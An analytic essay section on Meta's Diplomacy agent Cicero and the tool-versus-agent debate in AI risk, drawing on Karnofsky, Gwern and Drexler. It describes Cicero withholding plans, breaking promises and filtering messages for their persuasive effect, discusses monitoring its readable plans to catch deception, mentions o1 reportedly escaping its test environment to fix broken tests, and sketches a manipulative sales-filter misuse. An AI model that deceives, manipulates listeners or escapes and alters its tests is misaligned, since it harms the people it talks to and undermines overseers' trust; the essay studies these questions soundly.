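*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made the distinction between tools and agents prominent in the debate about AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute wanted to ensure that a future AI far more intelligent than people would have goals in harmony with human goals. Karnofsky thought that releasing such an AI would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if 100 leading experts had checked its design, and he asked why anyone had to build an agent at all.

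His model for an alternative was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He described the difference as two short programs:

- A tool calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D, and then summarises the calculation for its user.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out A.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these steps in nearly all modern software. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, because its instructions are to calculate and report, not to maximize P.

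Cicero's planner fits this description well. P is Cicero's expected score, D is the board and Cicero's conversations, and A is a set of orders. In the league, Cicero submitted the orders itself. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues later used the planner in what Karnofsky called "tool mode" by offering Cicero's moves and messages to human players as advice, which the players could ignore and usually did.

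Cicero's messages are harder to fit into the idea of a tool, because they change the data for its next calculation. It may need to write to Italy to find out what Italy will do. Karnofsky answered a similar objection by saying that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. A tool version of Cicero could therefore recommend asking Italy about Bohemia and leave the asking to its user. This would protect the user's freedom to decide, but it would do little for Italy if the tool also chose the wording most likely to persuade Italy.

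### Why developers might build agents anyway

The independent writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons, one of them economic. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. By Bakhtin and colleagues' figures, Cicero sent a message every 49 seconds on average in the league. A person approving them would have had less than a minute to check each message against the board and the conversation.

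The research organisation RAND estimated this incentive with an economic model. In its simulations for 2025 to 2045, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year with AI agents than with AI that only assists people. The model assumes that developers solve the safety problems of agents, so it estimates the incentive to build agents but not the consequences of building unsafe ones.

Gwern's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth making, and it can still give advice when acting doesn't help. Cicero's support for this is mixed, because self-play clearly improved its planning, but its ability to write came entirely from predicting text in fixed datasets.

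In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed another alternative to a single powerful agent. He expected general intelligence to come from many AI services, each with a limited task such as translation. Some services might be agents, but he argued that together they would not be equivalent to one agent maximising one goal.

Drexler also drew a distinction between advisers that matters for Cicero's messages. An adviser that aims for the best result has a reason to manipulate its client's decision, because the result depends on it, whereas one that works out what would happen under each option and reports the downsides and risks can do so without preferring any of them. Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

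By 2022, language models had added a new kind of system to this debate. A model trained only to predict text can write as a character with a goal, and then as that character's enemy, without pursuing either goal itself. An influential account from that year called such models simulators and compared them to the laws of physics, which apply to people with plans as well as to rocks. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier compared OpenAI's GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. He also suggested it might be an engine that could drive such agents, which is close to how Meta used its much smaller language model in Cicero.

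### Which parts of Cicero had a goal?

None of these general arguments was about Cicero, but we can apply them to its parts.

| Part | Does it aim for a high score? | What does it choose? | How does it model other people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model | No, it predicts what a person would write | The words of each draft | Through patterns in human messages |
| Anchor policy | No, it predicts what a person would order | Nothing, but it helps draw up the shortlist | It predicts their orders from conversations |
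| Value function | No, it estimates every player's final score | Nothing | It estimates what a position is worth to them |
| Planner | Yes | Cicero's orders, and the moves to ask others for | It assumes they follow both habit and self-interest |
| Value filter | Yes | Which drafts to discard | It predicts how each draft would change the reader's orders |

The dialogue model fits the simulator account because it learned only to predict human messages and writes in support of whatever intent it receives.

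Cicero's dialogue model imitates people who were trying to win. They bargained, flattered each other and made excuses, so the model can do the same without having any goal of its own. A person reading its messages could find them just as persuasive as if it had one.

The value function resembles the part of Google Maps that scores routes. It doesn't change the board itself, but the planner uses its estimates to choose the orders Cicero submits. The planner also looks for the other player's move that would be best for Cicero, so Cicero's goal affects the moves it requests in messages as well as its own orders.

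Drexler's distinction applies most directly to the value filter. Cicero could in principle have told Italy what would probably happen if it supported the attack on Bohemia and if it didn't. Instead, the filter discards some of the drafts that would probably lead Italy to respond in the ways worst for Cicero. The filter makes only a small difference, but it means Cicero chose some of its words for their effect on the listener.

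Cicero's agency was also narrow. It had nothing to gain outside the current game, and it didn't plan how its messages would affect its relationships with other players over several turns. In a game that Meta filmed, a person who knew that all six opponents were copies of Cicero won by exploiting their tendency not to retaliate.

An author of the paper replied that the team had designed Cicero for anonymous games. Players in those games have to assume that anyone they betray might retaliate, so Cicero benefits from the threat of retaliation without having to retaliate. This is a sensible way to play, but it depends on the other players not knowing that they are playing Cicero. Cicero's play also shows that a system can be an agent without having anything like a person's long-term plans or grudges.

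### A text predictor inside an agent

Some of the first reactions to Cicero were alarmed. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked researchers that November to agree not to train AI to superhuman levels at Diplomacy with negotiation. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson joked that there was "nothing to see here", just an AI learning to plan world conquest and betray people. A commenter in one online discussion said the public could easily think of GPT-3 or an image generator as a tool, but Cicero would feel more like an agent.

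There is a serious argument behind these reactions. Meta's researchers connected a text predictor to a planner and got a system that negotiates to win. Someone who had called the original model safe because it had no goals would have been right about the model, but could have inferred little from that about what people could build with it.

The value filter also looks like a small example of the pressure Gwern described. A dialogue model that put the real plan into words could have revealed an attack to its victim, so Bakhtin and colleagues added a filter that judges messages by their effect on Cicero's prospects. They also suggest that a future system might use dialogue "more strategically" if it considered how its messages affect relationships in the long run. Both are ways to improve play by giving the goal more influence over what the system says.

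Still, Meta set out to build an agent from the start, and the project had no customers or commercial rivals, so competition didn't push it to turn a tool into an agent. The value filter may not even have improved Cicero's results, since Cicero did no worse in simulated games without its intents and filters. Cicero therefore shows that developers can easily put a text predictor inside an agent, but it is much weaker evidence that competition will force them to. Later commercial agents, which companies built by giving chat models tools and tasks, are better evidence for Gwern's economic argument.

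### Can a separate planner contain the goal?

The same design can also seem reassuring. If the goal affects only the planner and the value filter, developers know where to look for it and can replace the value function without retraining the language model. Bakhtin and colleagues came close to this view when they credited the planner with keeping Cicero's dialogue largely honest.

An AI safety researcher who discussed the paper online argued that systems made of separate parts with readable connections are usually easier to test and understand than one large network. He also thought that the parts of Cicero that describe its intended moves could be useful elsewhere, combined with a planner that put less weight on winning and changed its plans less readily.

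Gwern disagreed in the same discussion. He argued that honesty, like security, is a property of a whole system, so a system made of honest components can still deceive. He suspected that Cicero's value estimates had come to reflect the benefits of betrayal during training. Self-play had no messages, so the value function can't have learned this from them, but it could certainly learn that attacking a neighbour who has left a border undefended is advantageous. This could lead Cicero to break a promise that matched its plan at the time.

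Cicero's honesty may also have depended partly on how limited its planner was. Adam Lerer, one of its developers, wrote that the team had abandoned deception in part because Cicero was bad at judging the long-term harm a lie would do to its position. His colleague Andrew Goff added that Cicero got better results when it was honest and worked with its allies. These remarks suggest that honesty was a good strategy for Cicero as well as a principle of its design. A planner that could predict exactly how much trust each lie would lose might lie less often, since it would account for harm that Cicero missed, but it could also identify the lies that would help it.

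Because Cicero's plans were readable, a developer who compared them with its messages during a game could have caught a message that contradicted the planned orders, as the automatic check tried to do. The developer could also have noticed a misleading omission when Cicero, playing England, asked Russia about Norway without mentioning the attack it was planning in the Barents Sea.

A promise that Cicero later broke would have been harder to foresee, because the plan would have matched the promise when Cicero made it. The developer could have spotted the problem only when the planner changed the plan, though often still in time to warn the other player. Nobody seems to have published a case of someone using the plans this way. Meta's researchers did know in advance that Cicero would withhold information, but they knew this because they had designed it to, not from reading the plans.

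A larger difficulty is that developers have mostly chosen other designs. In November 2022, one commenter predicted that within a year or two someone would replace Cicero's many specialised parts with a more general model. In 2024, Richelieu, which used GPT-4 to plan, roughly matched Cicero. Most general-purpose agents now plan inside the language model too. Developers can read the goal they give the model and any reasoning it writes down, but they have no separate calculation of expected scores to inspect or replace.

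*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

It made sense to call Cicero's dialogue model goalless because it was never trained with reinforcement learning. If developers reward a language model for completing tasks, we can no longer assume that it has no goals just because it started as a text predictor. Adding a separate planner to steer it would not necessarily help, because the model might have learned aims that the planner doesn't control.

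### How much can a board game tell us?

Many people who discussed Cicero thought it should hardly change anyone's mind about AI risk. One compared its broken promises to those of computer players in the strategy game Civilization, which sometimes attack despite a peace treaty, and found it odd to call this deception. Another saw no new techniques in the paper and thought general language models were much more worrying. A few, including Gwern, thought the project was more revealing about Meta, which had chosen to teach an AI this particular game.

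Cicero's specialised design supports the sceptics. In *What does Meta AI's Diplomacy-winning Cicero mean for AI?*, the AI researchers Marcus and Davis (2022) admired how Cicero combined language with action but called it "heavily prestructured", with a bespoke architecture of many modules. They were unsure how far the details would transfer to other problems. They were mainly interested in how to build AI, not in whether Cicero counted as an agent. They took Cicero as a sign that machine learning might be most valuable inside carefully structured systems, and that making models ever larger was not the only way forward.

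Gwern drew the opposite lesson about structure, expecting simpler systems to overtake hand-built ones like Cicero. He had predicted in 2020 that larger models would soon master Diplomacy with negotiation. Richelieu's results mostly support him, although structure still helped, since GPT-4 needed a series of written steps and a memory to match Cicero.

This disagreement affects how much we can learn from Cicero about containing an AI's goal. If long-run performance depends on carefully designed modules, developers will have a practical reason to keep planning separate from the language model, and they will get any safety benefit as well. If large general models do better without the modules, developers will have to give up some performance to keep the separation. We can't tell from Cicero which is true, because nobody has compared it with an equally well-resourced system that plans inside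 its language model.

Although Diplomacy is a game, Cicero's example is enough to refute two general ideas. The first is that a system must be a tool if its language model has no goals, and the second is that a system can't mislead people if its language model receives only its real plans. Neither refutation depends on the details of the game. But we can't generalize from how often Cicero misled people, or how much it gained by doing so, because both depend on Diplomacy's rules and on players who expect to be misled.

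Meta's researchers reasoned similarly about misuse. They noted that any manipulation by Cicero was limited to plans in a board game, but worried about what similar methods could do elsewhere. For example, a company could replace Cicero's score with sales revenue and have a filter discard the messages least likely to make a customer buy. The dialogue model might be as free of goals as Cicero's. The company would still need to predict what people buy after different conversations. Meta used thousands of recorded games to predict Diplomacy orders, but we can't judge from Cicero's results how well this would work for sales.
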